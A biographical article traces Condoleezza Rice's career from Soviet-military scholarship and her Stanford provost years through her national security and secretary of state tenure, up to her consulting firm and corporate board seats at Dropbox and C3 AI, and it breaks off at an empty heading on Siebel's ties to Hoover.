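# Condoleezza Rice: from Soviet specialist to Hoover Institution director, and how technology became a theme

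## How did a specialist on the Soviet bloc's armies come to run Stanford's budget?

Condoleezza Rice, born in Birmingham, Alabama, in 1954, is an American political scientist whose career has alternated between Stanford University and Washington. From 1993 to 1999 she was Stanford's provost, the university's chief academic and budget officer, who ranks second to its president. Under President George W. Bush she was national security advisor from 2001 to 2005 and secretary of state from 2005 to 2009. The national security advisor brings the departments' views and disputes to the president and runs the staff of the National Security Council (NSC), the White House body that coordinates US foreign, defense and intelligence policy. Since September 2020 Rice has directed the Hoover Institution, a public policy research center at Stanford with its own fellows, donors and board of overseers.

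### From the piano to the Czechoslovak army

Rice entered the University of Denver as a music student. After her second year she went to the Aspen Music Festival and School, met players she thought were more gifted, and began to doubt that she had a future as a pianist. She found another subject in a course on international politics taught by Josef Korbel, the father of future secretary of state Madeleine Albright. Rice has described Korbel as a central figure in her life. She earned a degree in political science in 1974 and a master's at Notre Dame in 1975, then returned to Denver for a doctorate. During these years she also studied Russian in Moscow and interned at RAND, a defense research organization.

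Rice's 1981 dissertation, *The Politics of Client Command*, examined the Communist Party and the army in Czechoslovakia, a Soviet client state, between 1948 and 1975. It grew into her book *The Soviet Union and the Czechoslovak Army, 1948-1983* (1984), which argues that Moscow could reach the Czechoslovak military both through the two countries' Communist parties and directly through its officers. The army therefore had to both defend the nation and serve a Soviet-controlled alliance, and Rice held that this double role shaped how generals and politicians dealt with each other at home.

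Joseph Kalvoda of Saint Joseph College in Connecticut, who assumed Rice was a man, harshly reviewed the book for the *American Historical Review* in 1985. The left-wing magazine CounterPunch reprinted the review in 2004, when Rice was in the White House. Kalvoda granted that the subject was difficult without access to Czechoslovak and Soviet documents, but he accused Rice of failing to separate fact from propaganda. He said she had cited a "former military scientist" without noticing that he was a communist agent, and had passed over the testimony of Jan Sejna, the highest-ranking officer to defect from the bloc. He also listed factual errors, such as her claim that Edvard Beneš gave orders as president in 1939, when he was teaching in Chicago.

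Kalvoda's most substantial objection was to Rice's explanation of why Czechoslovakia did not fight the Soviet invasion in 1968. She attributed it to a tradition of passivity, and he cited cases in which Czechs and Slovaks had fought. His objections damage the book as history more than its thesis about Soviet influence on officers, which he stated but did not try to refute.

Rice had meanwhile added a second specialty in arms control, the agreements and safety measures by which rival states limit weapons or lower the risk of their use. Decades later she would use it as a model for technology policy. In 1980–81 she held a Ford Foundation fellowship in Stanford's arms control program, which trained people in both Soviet studies and international security. Stanford hired her in 1981 as an assistant professor and as assistant director of its Center for International Security and Arms Control.

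### The Pentagon and the White House

In 1986 Rice went to the US Joint Chiefs of Staff on a Council on Foreign Relations fellowship and worked on nuclear strategic planning as a special assistant. She had studied an army through secondary literature, and the job let her watch military planning from the inside.

Brent Scowcroft, who had been Gerald Ford's national security advisor, noticed Rice at a meeting of arms control experts at Stanford in 1985. When he took the same job under George H. W. Bush in 1989, he asked her to be his Soviet expert. She joined the National Security Council staff that February as director of Soviet and East European affairs and later became senior director.

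The Berlin Wall opened nine months after Rice arrived. She helped develop the administration's policy of supporting German unification and sat on the US delegation to the "2 + 4" talks, in which the two German states and the four main wartime powers (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and France) settled the terms. She also went with Bush to summits with Mikhail Gorbachev in Malta, Washington and Helsinki. Bush introduced her to Gorbachev as the person who "tells me everything I know about the Soviet Union." She later wrote a history of German unification with Philip Zelikow.

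Some accounts also credit Rice with the speech Bush gave in Kyiv on August 1, 1991, which warned Ukrainians against "suicidal nationalism" and which the columnist William Safire mocked as "Chicken Kiev." The dates make this doubtful. She left the NSC staff in March 1991, according to her official Hoover Institution biography. Serhii Plokhy's *The Last Empire* (2014), which covers the trip in detail, identifies Ed Hewett as Bush's special adviser on Soviet affairs that July. Plokhy describes the US ambassador arguing over the wording with an unnamed speechwriter on the flight to Kyiv, and does not mention Rice in this account. She could have contributed from California, but that would need separate evidence.

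Stanford News' *President Gerhard Casper selects Condoleezza Rice to be next Stanford provost* (1993) dates her tenure, a permanent post, to 1987, well before she left for Washington. This raises a similar problem for the usual explanation of her return to Stanford, that a longer absence would have ended her chance of tenure.

After Rice returned to California, George Shultz became her patron. He had been Ronald Reagan's secretary of state and was by then a fellow at Hoover. Shultz brought her into a lunch club that met every few weeks to discuss foreign affairs. In 1992 he recommended her for the board of the oil company Chevron, which was pursuing a $10 billion project in Kazakhstan and had use for a Soviet specialist. She went on to serve on a series of other corporate boards.

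### An unlikely provost

Gerhard Casper, then provost of the University of Chicago, met Rice in February 1992, when she and other members of Stanford's presidential search committee came to evaluate him. He got the job, and a year later he needed a provost. He chaired that search himself, according to Stanford News Service's *Provost search committee named*. He chose Rice in May 1993.

At 38, she became the youngest person, the first woman and the first Black person to hold the office. Casper said her "academic values, her intellectual range, her eloquence" had impressed him and that he had come to admire her judgment. He also wanted people of her generation in the university's leadership. In 2002 he told *The New Yorker* that it would be disingenuous to deny that her sex, race and youth had been on his mind.

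Rice had little management experience. Stanford News gives a long list of her qualifications, including work at the White House, directing graduate studies in political science and serving on many committees, one of which chose a football coach. The list doesn't include a deanship or department chair. Casper seems to have chosen her for her judgment under pressure rather than for a record with budgets. She became a full professor the same year.

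### What happened to the deficit

According to the most common account of her first years, Rice inherited a $20 million deficit, promised to balance the budget in two years, and then announced a record surplus of more than $14.5 million. Stanford's own releases support the overall improvement better than they support the specific figures.

In the fall of 1993, according to Stanford News Service's *Rice plans cuts*, Rice asked for reductions of $18 million to $20 million over three years. University officers were then predicting a shortfall of $10 million to $15 million in the 1995 operating budget, excluding the Medical School. New federal rules were about to reduce government payments for research overhead, and Rice also wanted several million dollars a year for building maintenance. The well-known $20 million figure therefore looks more like her savings target than an existing deficit,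 although The Stanford Daily's *Fighting for the future* (2014) gives $18–20 million as the annual deficit. The cuts began before Rice, with a $22 million program in 1990 and a $43 million package of cuts and new income in 1992.

Stanford's budget officers used to estimate how fast costs would grow and then raise tuition and other income to match. Rice started from expected revenue and made spending fit. She told central administrative units to show what they would drop if they had 95 percent of the previous year's money, and what they would drop at 90 percent, for up to three years in a row. Over three years, the cuts would total roughly 15 to 30 percent. She would then choose among the proposals. Units could keep any money left at the end of the year, and departments lost their automatic yearly increase of "inflation plus a little."

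The cuts for 1994–95 fell mostly on administration. Stanford News Service's *University continues to face shortfall in unrestricted budget* lists $2.2 million from Finance, $1 million from Student Affairs, $500,000 from the Legal Office (a fifth of its general funds), $497,000 from the president's and provost's office, and smaller sums elsewhere. The schools had to find $1 million, partly from faculty turnover. When a professor left, the post went back to Rice, who could reassign it at a junior salary and keep the difference.

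She used an argument from her old field to defend choosing which programs to cut. Stanford News Service's *Student Affairs budget cut proposals announced at 'Town Meeting'* reports that at a town meeting in February 1994, she said across-the-board cuts only make everybody weaker, and reminded the audience that she had studied a country that centralized its planning and "collapsed under its own weight." The analogy is slightly odd, because equal cuts are not central planning, and moving vacant professorships into the provost's office made Stanford more centralized.

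The significance of the $14.5 million surplus depends on which budget it belongs to. Stanford's unrestricted budget held the money it could spend on general operations. Its consolidated budget also included gifts, grants and contracts tied to particular purposes, along with self-supporting businesses. The plan for 1994–95 showed a consolidated surplus of about $17 million but an unrestricted shortfall of $4.8 million, and Rice told the Faculty Senate that the surplus did not fix the shortfall. A $14.5 million surplus a year or so later could therefore have been a large improvement if it was in the unrestricted budget, or close to normal if it was in the consolidated one.

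There is better evidence that the repair was real. The $4.8 million gap in the first budget Rice drew up was entirely in the Medical School, which was to cover it from its own reserves. The rest of the university was already due to break even, but she still wanted another $12 million in cuts over the following two years. According to Stanford News Service's *Rice outlines budget pressures for fiscal year 1998*, by December 1996 the current budget included a $12 million unrestricted reserve and money for new academic programs, whereas three years earlier she had found every dollar committed. Stanford's plan for 1999–2000, drawn up as she was leaving, forecast a consolidated surplus of $7 million on spending of $1.64 billion, the smallest surplus in several years.

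### The ethnic centers and the hunger strike

Student Affairs, which lost $1 million in that first round, housed four centers for Black, Chicano, Asian American and American Indian students. In late 1993 its head warned that it might lose up to 30 percent of its funding over three years, and a hiring freeze stopped the search for a new head of the American Indian program. About 300 students protested on January 11, 1994. Cecilia Burciaga, a senior administrator in the division, told them that all four centers together cost $529,000 a year and provided a lot for a little money (Stanford News Service, 1994). Students described the centers as homes and their staff as family.

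Rice said she had asked every unit to do the same planning exercise and had not ordered any cuts. At the February meeting, a student complained that no students or faculty had sat on the committee that drew up the proposals. "This is not a committee," Rice replied, saying that these were the people who ran the units. That was accurate, but the student was objecting that only those people had drawn up the proposals.

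The dean of students promised at the same meeting that the centers would escape major cuts, and the next budget left them alone, according to *SOCC Protests Against Budget Cuts*, an article in the student newspaper The Stanford Review. Rice later gave each center an extra $25,000 for two years. Some profiles say that she tried to merge the centers and failed, but the 1994 releases mention a milder step, a request for a restructuring plan.

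Stanford laid off Burciaga, its highest-ranking Latino administrator, that spring after 20 years. On May 1, people at a campus movie night shouted slurs during a short film about grape pickers. Three days later, four Chicana students pitched tents in the main quad and began a hunger strike. They wanted Stanford to give Burciaga a new post, create a Chicano studies major, ban grapes on campus in support of farmworkers, and set up a community center in East Palo Alto, a poor city nearby.

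Casper and Rice negotiated in person. They would not change their position on Burciaga, saying that no high-level posts were open, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Stanford Students Fast For Minority Awareness*. They agreed only to consider the other demands. In Stanford News Service's *Statement by the President and Provost, May 6, 1994* (1994), they set up a committee on grapes with a deadline at the end of the fall quarter, agreed that Rice would "entertain a proposal" for a Chicano studies program, and promised to explore support for student projects in East Palo Alto. They also acknowledged Burciaga's work as a mentor. The students' organization accepted by majority vote, and the strike ended on May 7.

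Rice said the bottom line was that "the University's processes were respected." A student newspaper editorial from the time, reprinted in The Stanford Daily's *Flashback Friday*, criticized the text for giving few concrete details and asking students for a leap of faith. On Chicano studies, that faith proved justified, as the committee's work led in 1996 to a program in comparative studies in race and ethnicity, with Chicano studies as one of its majors.

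### Women, minorities and tenure

The argument over the faculty lasted longer. Stanford had applied affirmative action, meaning deliberate efforts to advance women and minorities, when deciding tenure. Rice departed from this practice, which drew protests. In December 1993 a committee reported that 43 percent of Stanford's departments had no tenured women. Rice endorsed 15 of its 16 recommendations and rejected the one calling for published hiring goals.

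Rice gave several reasons for not setting targets, according to Stanford News Service's *Report on women's recruitment earns faculty, administrative support*. She said Stanford lacked the experience to set sensible ones, some women and minorities found them offensive, and other universities had recently run into trouble with theirs. She preferred to question deans about their records when they came to her for money. The anthropologist Sylvia Yanagisako asked how that could work without public goals or rewards and punishments. Rice said that departments, not provosts, make appointments. Myra Strober, who had chaired the committee, was willing to let her try, and thought that putting the issue in the budget letter was in some ways stronger than what the committee had asked for.

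Women's share of the faculty rose only slightly, from 17.8 percent in 1995 to 18.1 percent in 1997, according to Stanford Magazine's *Progress Steady but Slow* (2012). Those figures include people outside the tenure line, so they don't separately measure what happened to tenure. In March 1997, Rice conceded to the Faculty Senate that progress "has not moved as quickly as we would like," Stanford News reported in *Uphill battle to improve status of women on the faculty*.

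Individual cases sharpened the dispute. When the deans turned down the historian Karen Sawislak for tenure in 1997, her colleague Joel Beinin counted seven cases in 15 years in which deans had overruled the history department on rank, hiring or tenure. The American Historical Association reported that six of the candidates were women and the other belonged to a minority. Most of those years came before Rice became provost, and the deans, rather than Rice, made the decisions.

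Rice's role is clearer in the case of the anthropologist Akhil Gupta. His department had backed him unanimously, but his dean had denied him tenure. Gupta appealed to Rice, who concluded in June 1997 that the process had been fair. In August a faculty board recommended tenure anyway and Casper approved it, according to Stanford News' *Faculty Board grants tenure to anthropologist Gupta*.

In 1998, 15 women on the faculty and staff filed a 400-page complaint with the federal government about promotion and tenure. The Labor Department closed the matter in Stanford's favor years later, when Rice was secretary of state. The New York Sun's *Lengthy Bias Inquiry Is Resolved in Stanford's Favor* reported that a department spokeswoman could not immediately detail the findings.

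By then Rice had long since left the provost's office. She announced her departure in December 1998. In Stanford Magazine's *Rice Steps Down to Pursue Her Passion*, she explained that a scholar can stay away from a field only so long before becoming "a dinosaur in it." She planned to work in the private sector and was already advising presidential candidate George W. Bush.

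## What did Rice do as national security advisor and secretary of state?

In 2000, a year before she became national security advisor, Rice set out a foreign policy program in *Campaign 2000: Promoting the National Interest*, an essay for the journal *Foreign Affairs*. She accused the Clinton administration of dealing with the world crisis by crisis and proposed five priorities instead: armed forces able to deter and win wars, free trade, closer alliances, broad relationships with Russia and China, and firmness toward "rogue regimes." She thought the military's job was to fight, and wrote that it "is most certainly not designed to build a civilian society."

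Rice suggested helping Saddam Hussein's opponents remove him, but she also trusted deterrence. She wrote that there was no need to panic if Iraq or North Korea acquired weapons of mass destruction, because any attempt to use them would bring "national obliteration." She treated terrorism mainly as something hostile states might use and did not mention al Qaeda.

As national security advisor from January 2001, Rice chaired the Principals Committee, where the secretaries of state and defense, the CIA director and other senior officials met without the president. She reported their disagreements to Bush and also advised him privately. When an advisor is as close to the president as Rice was, giving advice can displace mediating between officials. The job did not require Senate confirmation, and she commanded no troops and ran no department.

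### The warnings before September 11

Rice kept on Richard Clarke, the Clinton White House's counterterrorism coordinator, and his team. In January 2001 Clarke sent her a paper warning that al Qaeda had a presence in the United States. *The System Was Blinking Red*, a chapter of the bipartisan 9/11 Commission's 2004 report, traces his later messages. On May 29 he wrote that when attacks came, "we will wonder what more we could have done to stop them." A month later he told Rice that the signs of planning "had reached a crescendo." Nearly all the specific threat reports concerned targets overseas, and American embassies and bases there took precautions.

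On July 10, CIA director George Tenet and his counterterrorism chief, Cofer Black, briefed Rice at the White House. Bob Woodward's *State of Denial* (2006) portrayed this as an emergency warning that she brushed off. Rice said she could not recall the specific meeting. She found it "incomprehensible" that she would have ignored word of an attack inside the country, according to The Herald's *Rice disputes report of terror warning*. CBS News' *State Dept. Confirms Rice CIA Briefing* reported that her spokesman then confirmed the meeting but said the information was not new.

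Tenet's testimony weakens Woodward's version. He told the commission in January 2004 that he believed Rice had taken the warning seriously. The White House's *The Rest of the Story* (2006) quotes Richard Ben-Veniste, a Democratic commissioner, saying that Tenet "never told us that he was brushed off." Rice's spokesman said she had asked for Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld and Attorney General John Ashcroft to get the same briefing, though Ashcroft complained in 2006 that nobody had given it to him. In 2009 the CIA was still withholding its records of the meeting in full, according to a requester's letter in the CIA's *Appeal Request*.

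Bush had asked several times whether any of the threats pointed to the United States. The CIA answered on August 6 with an item titled "Bin Ladin Determined to Strike in US" in his daily intelligence brief. It was the 36th item that year on Bin Ladin or al Qaeda and the first about an attack in the United States.

The White House at first refused to let Rice testify publicly about this, then relented. In the 9/11 Commission's *Ninth Public Hearing* (2004), held on April 8, she described the brief as "historical information based on old reporting." Most of it did date from 1997 to 1999, but it also mentioned a call to an American embassy in May 2001 about a planned attack with explosives, and FBI information on "patterns of suspicious activity in this country consistent with preparations for hijackings."

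Rice also testified that the FBI had told all 56 of its field offices to step up surveillance of suspected terrorists. An NSC staff document described such an order, but the FBI could find no record of it, only an April message that asked for information on extremists without mentioning a domestic threat. Rice's deputy, Stephen Hadley, told the commission that he and Rice had not thought it was their job to coordinate domestic agencies. The commissioners concluded that those agencies had no plan and that nobody directed them.

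Rice's defense was that no "silver bullet" could have prevented the attacks, because law and habit kept the CIA and the FBI from sharing what they knew. She had already told a Detroit radio station in October 2000 that the two agencies had to cooperate better, or the country might wake up to find that Bin Ladin had succeeded on its territory. She told the commission that 233 days in office were too few to fix the problem. This is a reasonable answer about restructuring the agencies, but it doesn't explain why the NSC held no meeting about the August 6 brief, or why nobody there checked what the FBI had sent to its offices.

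On September 4, a week before the attacks, the principals approved a strategy for eliminating al Qaeda. Nobody can know whether more pressure from the White House that summer would have exposed the plot. The FBI began looking for two of the hijackers in late August, but an analyst marked the request "routine," which gave the New York office 30 days to respond. The commission blamed institutions and, according to The New York Review of Books, had decided against blaming individuals so that its report would be unanimous.

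### The case for war in Iraq

Rice made her best-known argument for confronting Iraq on September 8, 2002, according to the transcript of CNN's *Interview with Condoleezza Rice* (2002), though some accounts date it to January 2003. She said there would always be some uncertainty about how quickly Saddam Hussein could get nuclear weapons, but that she did not want "the smoking gun to be a mushroom cloud." By this reasoning, gaps in the intelligence were a reason to act sooner. She also said the burden of proof lay with Iraq.

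Two years earlier, Rice had thought deterrence would hold even if Iraq acquired nuclear weapons. The Foreign Service Journal (2005) found the change strange for a scholar of the Cold War, when deterrence had restrained much stronger enemies. Rice explained the change in *Rethinking the National Interest* (2008) by saying that September 11 had given the country "a new perspective on what constituted threats."

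In the same CNN interview, Rice said Iraq was importing aluminum tubes "only really suited for nuclear weapons programs," meaning as parts for centrifuges, the spinning machines that enrich uranium. Almost a year earlier, Energy Department experts had told her staff that the tubes were probably for small artillery rockets, according to six unnamed officials who spoke to The New York Times. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, the experts reasoned that the tubes matched ones Iraq had bought for rockets in the 1980s, that Iraq had already tested better centrifuges than these tubes could make, and that there was no sign of Iraq trying to buy the hundreds of thousands of other parts it would need. The State Department's intelligence branch agreed with the Energy Department experts.

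Rice had some support for her claim. The CIA believed that the tubes were for centrifuges, and she pointed out that this was the agency's judgment and not the White House's, according to an article archived by Global Policy Forum. The US Department of Energy's *Iraq* (2002), a technical note written five days after the interview, rejected the centrifuge theory but accepted part of her conclusion, finding that Iraq was reviving its nuclear program. That agreement may have been worth little, since the Carnegie Endowment (2005), a think tank, cites an intelligence officer who thought the department's position had "made sense politically but not substantively."

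In 2004 Rice said that she had known of a dispute over the tubes but "didn't really know the nature" of it, according to The New York Sun's *Rice Says She Knew of Doubts Over Key Iraqi Nuclear Intelligence*. This may clear her of lying, but it is a poor defense for an official whose job was to bring such disputes to the president. The tubes were the main physical evidence for the nuclear claim, and she had presented them on television as if nobody disagreed.

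Bush also told Congress in January 2003 that Iraq had sought uranium in Africa. That July, Hadley admitted that the CIA had sent him two memos warning against the claim, as Lehrer recalled in The American Presidency Project's *Interview of Dr. Condoleezza Rice by Jim Lehrer* (2003). Rice accepted personal responsibility for the episode.

The United States invaded Iraq in March 2003. The Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country afterward, found no stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons and concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear program in 1991, though Saddam Hussein hoped to rebuild his arsenal once sanctions ended. The WMD Commission (2005), a panel Bush appointed to study the failure, concluded that the intelligence agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all their prewar judgments. Rice repeated a mistake that most of these agencies had made, but she expressed more certainty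 than the evidence allowed.

### Interrogation and surveillance

In March 2002 the CIA captured Abu Zubaydah, who it believed was a senior al Qaeda leader. It wanted to interrogate him using methods that included waterboarding, which makes a prisoner feel he is drowning. According to an account the Senate Intelligence Committee released in April 2009, Rice told Tenet on July 17, 2002, that the CIA could proceed if the Justice Department found the methods legal. The department approved them in a secret memo on August 1, and the CIA waterboarded Abu Zubaydah at least 83 times that month. In 2003, Rice attended a meeting with Vice President Dick Cheney and Ashcroft where officials reaffirmed the program.

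In 2008, Rice had told another Senate committee in writing that she attended meetings on interrogation but could not recall the details. She did not mention giving Tenet approval. When a Stanford student challenged her in April 2009, she said she "didn't authorize anything" and had only "conveyed the authorization of the administration" to the CIA, subject to legal clearance.

This is a plausible description of the job, since a national security advisor does not command the CIA, but it leaves open whose decision she was conveying. The Senate committee's longer report of 2014 found no CIA record of anyone briefing Bush on the specific techniques before April 2006, but Bush wrote in his memoir that he approved them in 2002. Rice passed on his decision if Bush is right, whereas she and other senior officials made it themselves if the CIA's records are complete.

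Rice's legal argument was weaker because it assumed what she needed to prove. She told the student that the administration had instructions to stay within the UN treaty against torture, and that anything the president approved therefore complied with it "by definition." In 2015, Human Rights Watch called for a criminal investigation of Rice and other officials, but no prosecutor has charged her.

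After September 11, Bush authorized the National Security Agency to intercept some Americans' international communications without warrants, which Rice also knew about. When The New York Times exposed the program in December 2005, she defended it on television as within the president's legal powers. Her support for it came up again in 2014, when she joined the board of the file-storage company Dropbox.

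### Democracy as a foreign policy

Bush nominated Rice as secretary of state in November 2004, and the Senate confirmed her on January 26, 2005, by 85 votes to 13. The 13 opposing votes were the most against any nominee for the office since 1825. Senator Barbara Boxer said the opponents wanted to hold Rice and the administration accountable for failures in Iraq and the war on terrorism.

At the 2004 hearing, Rice had blamed the United States for ignoring a "freedom deficit" in the Middle East. She turned this criticism into policy in a speech at the American University in Cairo on June 20, 2005. For 60 years, she said, her country had "pursued stability at the expense of democracy" in the region and had achieved neither. She named Egypt and Saudi Arabia, both American allies, among the governments that had to change.

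In a speech at Georgetown University on January 18, 2006, Rice set out "transformational diplomacy", which she described as working with partners to build democratic, well-governed states that meet their people's needs and behave responsibly abroad. Embassies would do more than report on governments and negotiate with them. She pointed out that the State Department had almost as many people in Germany as in India, which had more than ten times the population, and announced that 100 posts would move from Europe and Washington to countries such as China, India, Nigeria and Lebanon. Diplomats would need expertise in two regions and two foreign languages, and would have to serve in difficult places. A single director would oversee foreign aid. The department's work on internet freedom began in the same period.

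A week after the Georgetown speech, Palestinians elected a parliament. Rice had insisted on holding the vote and had persuaded Israel to let Palestinians in East Jerusalem take part. Hamas, which the United States classes as a terrorist organization, won 74 of the 132 seats. Rice admitted that her department had not expected the result.

Rice continued to defend holding the Palestinian election but refused to deal with Hamas, which had won it. The United States, the European Union, Russia and the United Nations demanded that Hamas renounce violence, recognize Israel and accept earlier agreements. When Hamas did not meet these terms, Western countries cut off aid to its government. The financier George Soros argued that this boycott strengthened the hard-liners in Hamas. In June 2007 Hamas took Gaza by force, leaving the Palestinians with two rival governments.

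Supporting an election does not oblige a government to fund whoever wins it, so Rice's position was less contradictory than it can look. Her mistake was to push ahead with an election in which Hamas ran while keeping its weapons, after she had said that groups refusing to disarm should have no place in politics. She seems to have had no plan for a Hamas victory.

Egypt was another disappointment. Ayman Nour, whose arrest had led Rice to postpone a visit in early 2005, ran for president that September and finished a distant second. A court sent him to prison in December, and he stayed there until after Rice left office. American pressure on Egypt eased after the Hamas victory. Rice later told the Council on Foreign Relations that she was still "quite confident" the emphasis on democracy would prove right.

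### Negotiating with North Korea

Under a 1994 agreement, North Korea had frozen its production of plutonium in exchange for fuel oil and the promise of two power reactors. In her 2000 essay, Rice called this an attempt at bribery, though she conceded that the United States could not easily set the agreement aside. She predicted that North Korea would one day threaten one missile test too many and get no further reward. The agreement broke down in late 2002, after American officials accused North Korea of secretly working on enriched uranium, a second route to a bomb. North Korea then left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, whose members, except for the five recognized nuclear powers, promise not to build nuclear weapons.

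The administration wanted China and other neighbors to help pressure North Korea, so it negotiated through six-party talks with both Koreas, China, Japan and Russia. In September 2005 North Korea agreed to abandon all its nuclear weapons and programs. In return it was to receive energy aid, steps toward normal relations and an assurance that the United States did not intend to attack it. The agreement did not specify when each step would happen.

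That same month, the US Treasury accused a bank in Macau of laundering money for North Korea, and the authorities there froze about $25 million. North Korea walked out of the talks, then tested missiles in July 2006 and its first nuclear device that October.

Rice then persuaded Bush to bargain again, over Cheney's objections. In February 2007, North Korea agreed to close its reactor at Yongbyon, disable the plant and declare all its nuclear programs in exchange for fuel oil or equivalent aid at each stage. It shut the reactor in July, carried out most of the disabling steps and blew up the cooling tower in June 2008. Its declaration that month covered plutonium but left open questions about uranium and about its help with a Syrian reactor that Israel had bombed in 2007.

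The talks failed over how to check North Korea's nuclear declaration. In October 2008 the United States took North Korea off its list of state sponsors of terrorism, relying partly on spoken assurances about inspections. In December North Korea refused to put in writing that inspectors could take samples. It tested a second device in May 2009, four months after Rice left office, and in 2010 it showed visiting American scientists a uranium enrichment plant. The deal kept the Yongbyon reactor shut until 2013, but Rice had given up the terrorism listing, one of her main bargaining chips, without getting a reliable way to find what North Korea was hiding.

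### The nuclear agreement with India

Rice had more success with India, which she had described in 2000 as a potential great power and a factor in China's calculations. The main obstacle to closer relations was India's nuclear arsenal, which it had built without signing the Non-Proliferation Treaty. US law barred the export of reactors and fuel to such a country unless it opened all its nuclear sites to international inspection. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, made up of the main exporting countries, had a similar rule. The group had formed in response to India's first nuclear test in 1974, which used plutonium from a reactor Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes.

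On July 18, 2005, Bush and Prime Minister Manmohan Singh announced an exception for India. Rice recalls in her memoir *No Higher Honor* (2011) that Singh nearly backed out the night before, and that she went to see him the next morning to save the deal.

India agreed to separate its civilian nuclear plants from its military ones and put 14 of its 22 reactors, counting those under construction, under permanent inspection by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). It also promised to continue its voluntary halt to nuclear tests, tighten its export controls and support talks on a treaty to end the production of bomb material. It kept its weapons and accepted no limit on making more. The United States agreed to change its own law, persuade the other nuclear suppliers to exempt India and help India secure a steady supply of fuel.

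Opponents argued that this undercut the treaty's basic bargain, in which countries gave up nuclear weapons in return for access to civilian technology, because India would now have both. They also worried that India, which was short of uranium, could run its power plants on imported fuel and save its own uranium for bombs.

Rice replied that India would not give up its weapons, so the realistic choice was between inspecting most of its reactors and inspecting only a few. She distinguished India, a democracy with a good record of not spreading nuclear technology, from Iran and North Korea, which had broken their treaty commitments. IAEA director Mohamed ElBaradei supported the deal on similar grounds. Rice's argument for more inspections was good, but it did not answer the point about uranium. Inspectors can check that imported fuel stays in civilian reactors but cannot stop India from using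 its own uranium for weapons.

The agreement took more than three years to complete. Singh's left-wing allies withdrew their support for his government over it in July 2008, and he narrowly survived a confidence vote. Several smaller countries in the Nuclear Suppliers Group resisted until September, when Rice telephoned their governments and India publicly repeated its promise not to test nuclear weapons. The Senate approved the agreement 86 to 13, and Rice signed it with India's foreign minister on October 10, 2008.

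India gained access to foreign uranium, and its relations with the United States grew much closer. American reactor companies gained less, because a 2010 Indian law exposed suppliers to damages after an accident. China later built more reactors for Pakistan, which had also stayed outside the treaty, but did not ask the suppliers' group for an exemption.

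## What has Rice done since leaving government?

Rice returned to Stanford in March 2009, about six weeks after leaving the State Department, as a professor of political science and a senior fellow at Hoover. In September 2010 she also became a professor at the Graduate School of Business, where she later taught a course on political risk.

She soon published two memoirs. *Extraordinary, Ordinary People* (2010) describes her upbringing in segregated Birmingham and her career up to the 2000 election. *No Higher Honor* (2011) covers the Bush years and gives her side of her disputes with Cheney and Rumsfeld. *Democracy* (2017) uses examples from countries such as Poland, Russia, Kenya and Colombia to argue that democratic institutions take decades to build and that outsiders should keep helping despite setbacks.

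### A firm that keeps its clients private

In November 2009 Rice started a consulting firm with Stephen Hadley, her former deputy and successor as national security advisor, and Anja Manuel, a lawyer who had worked on South Asia in Rice's State Department. Robert Gates, defense secretary under Bush and Barack Obama, joined after leaving the Pentagon in 2011, and the firm became RiceHadleyGates. It is now Rice, Hadley, Gates & Manuel.

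Rice's profile at the Hoover Institution describes the business as "an international strategic consulting firm." Its partners advise executives on how foreign politics and regulation could affect their companies' plans, especially in emerging markets. The firm publishes no client list, and American law doesn't require one from consultants who only give advice, although lobbyists must disclose who pays them.

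At least two of the firm's clients have become publicly known anyway. The firm had advised the file-storage company Dropbox for about a year before Rice joined Dropbox's board in 2014, and the oil company ExxonMobil was also a client. In late 2016, Gates and Rice recommended Exxon's chief executive, Rex Tillerson, to President-elect Donald Trump as secretary of state, and Trump chose him. They may well have thought Tillerson the best candidate, but his company was paying their firm. Without a client list, nobody outside the firm can tell how often Rice's public advice concerns a client's business.

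### Dropbox and the 2014 protest

Dropbox announced Rice's appointment in April 2014. Opponents quickly set up a website called Drop Dropbox to urge users to close their accounts unless the company removed her. They objected to her part in the Iraq war and in the CIA's interrogation program, and above all to her support for wiretapping without warrants. The timing made this worse, because ten months earlier Edward Snowden had leaked documents on the National Security Agency's surveillance, and one of them listed Dropbox as a company the agency hoped to add to its program for collecting data from internet firms.

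Dropbox's chief executive, Drew Houston, answered within days. He wrote that Rice's knowledge of international markets would help the company expand abroad and that its commitment to users' privacy would not change, and he conceded that Dropbox should have made this clear from the start. His answer addressed the concern about users' files but not the complaint that the company was honoring someone with Rice's record, which probably only her removal would have settled. She stayed through Dropbox's 2018 stock market listing until May 2021.

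Rice also joined the board of KiOR in 2011, a company that tried to make fuel from wood and went bankrupt in 2014. She has been a director of Makena Capital Management, which invests for endowments. Stanford HAI's *Condoleezza Rice* lists her as a member of the advisory council of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, and the Reagan Foundation's *Condoleezza Rice* lists her as a trustee of Ronald Reagan's presidential foundation.

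### Almost 17 years at C3 AI

Her longest directorship in technology was at C3 AI, which sells AI software that large organizations use for tasks such as forecasting demand. Thomas Siebel, who had earlier founded the software company Siebel Systems, started C3 AI in 2009, and Rice joined the board that December. Her joining is poor evidence of an early interest in AI, because the company mainly sold software for managing energy use and carbon emissions at the time and took its present name about a decade later.

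Rice is no longer a director of C3 AI, though Wikipedia still lists her as one. C3 AI's *Proxy Statement* (2025), the document a public company sends shareholders before its annual vote, lists her term as ending in 2026. C3 AI's *Proxy Statement* (2026), dated August 27, says she chose not to stand again and that her service would expire at the annual meeting on October 26, 2026. By late November, the company's *Board of Directors* page no longer listed her. The company thanked her for her "many years of service" and gave no reason for her departure.

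C3 AI paid its outside directors no cash. It gave them stock options, which are rights to buy shares later at a fixed price. Rice received options worth an estimated $349,999 when granted in the fiscal year that ended in April 2025, and $349,989 in the following one. She could end up with much more than these amounts or nothing.

In October 2025, C3.ai granted Rice options to buy 28,628 shares at $19.16 each until October 2035, according to FinancialReports' *C3.ai, Inc. — Director's Dealing 2025* (2025), a copy of her filing with the securities regulator. She would earn an eighth of the options each quarter for two years, provided she was still a director and attended that quarter's board meeting in person. On those terms, she would lose roughly half of the grant if she left after about a year.

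In August 2026 Rice held 75,286 shares of C3 AI, including 587 in a trust, and options on another 518,870. Together these came to less than half a percent of the company's stock. She did not have to sell any of them when she left the board, so she may still have a financial interest in the company.

### Siebel's ties to Hoover

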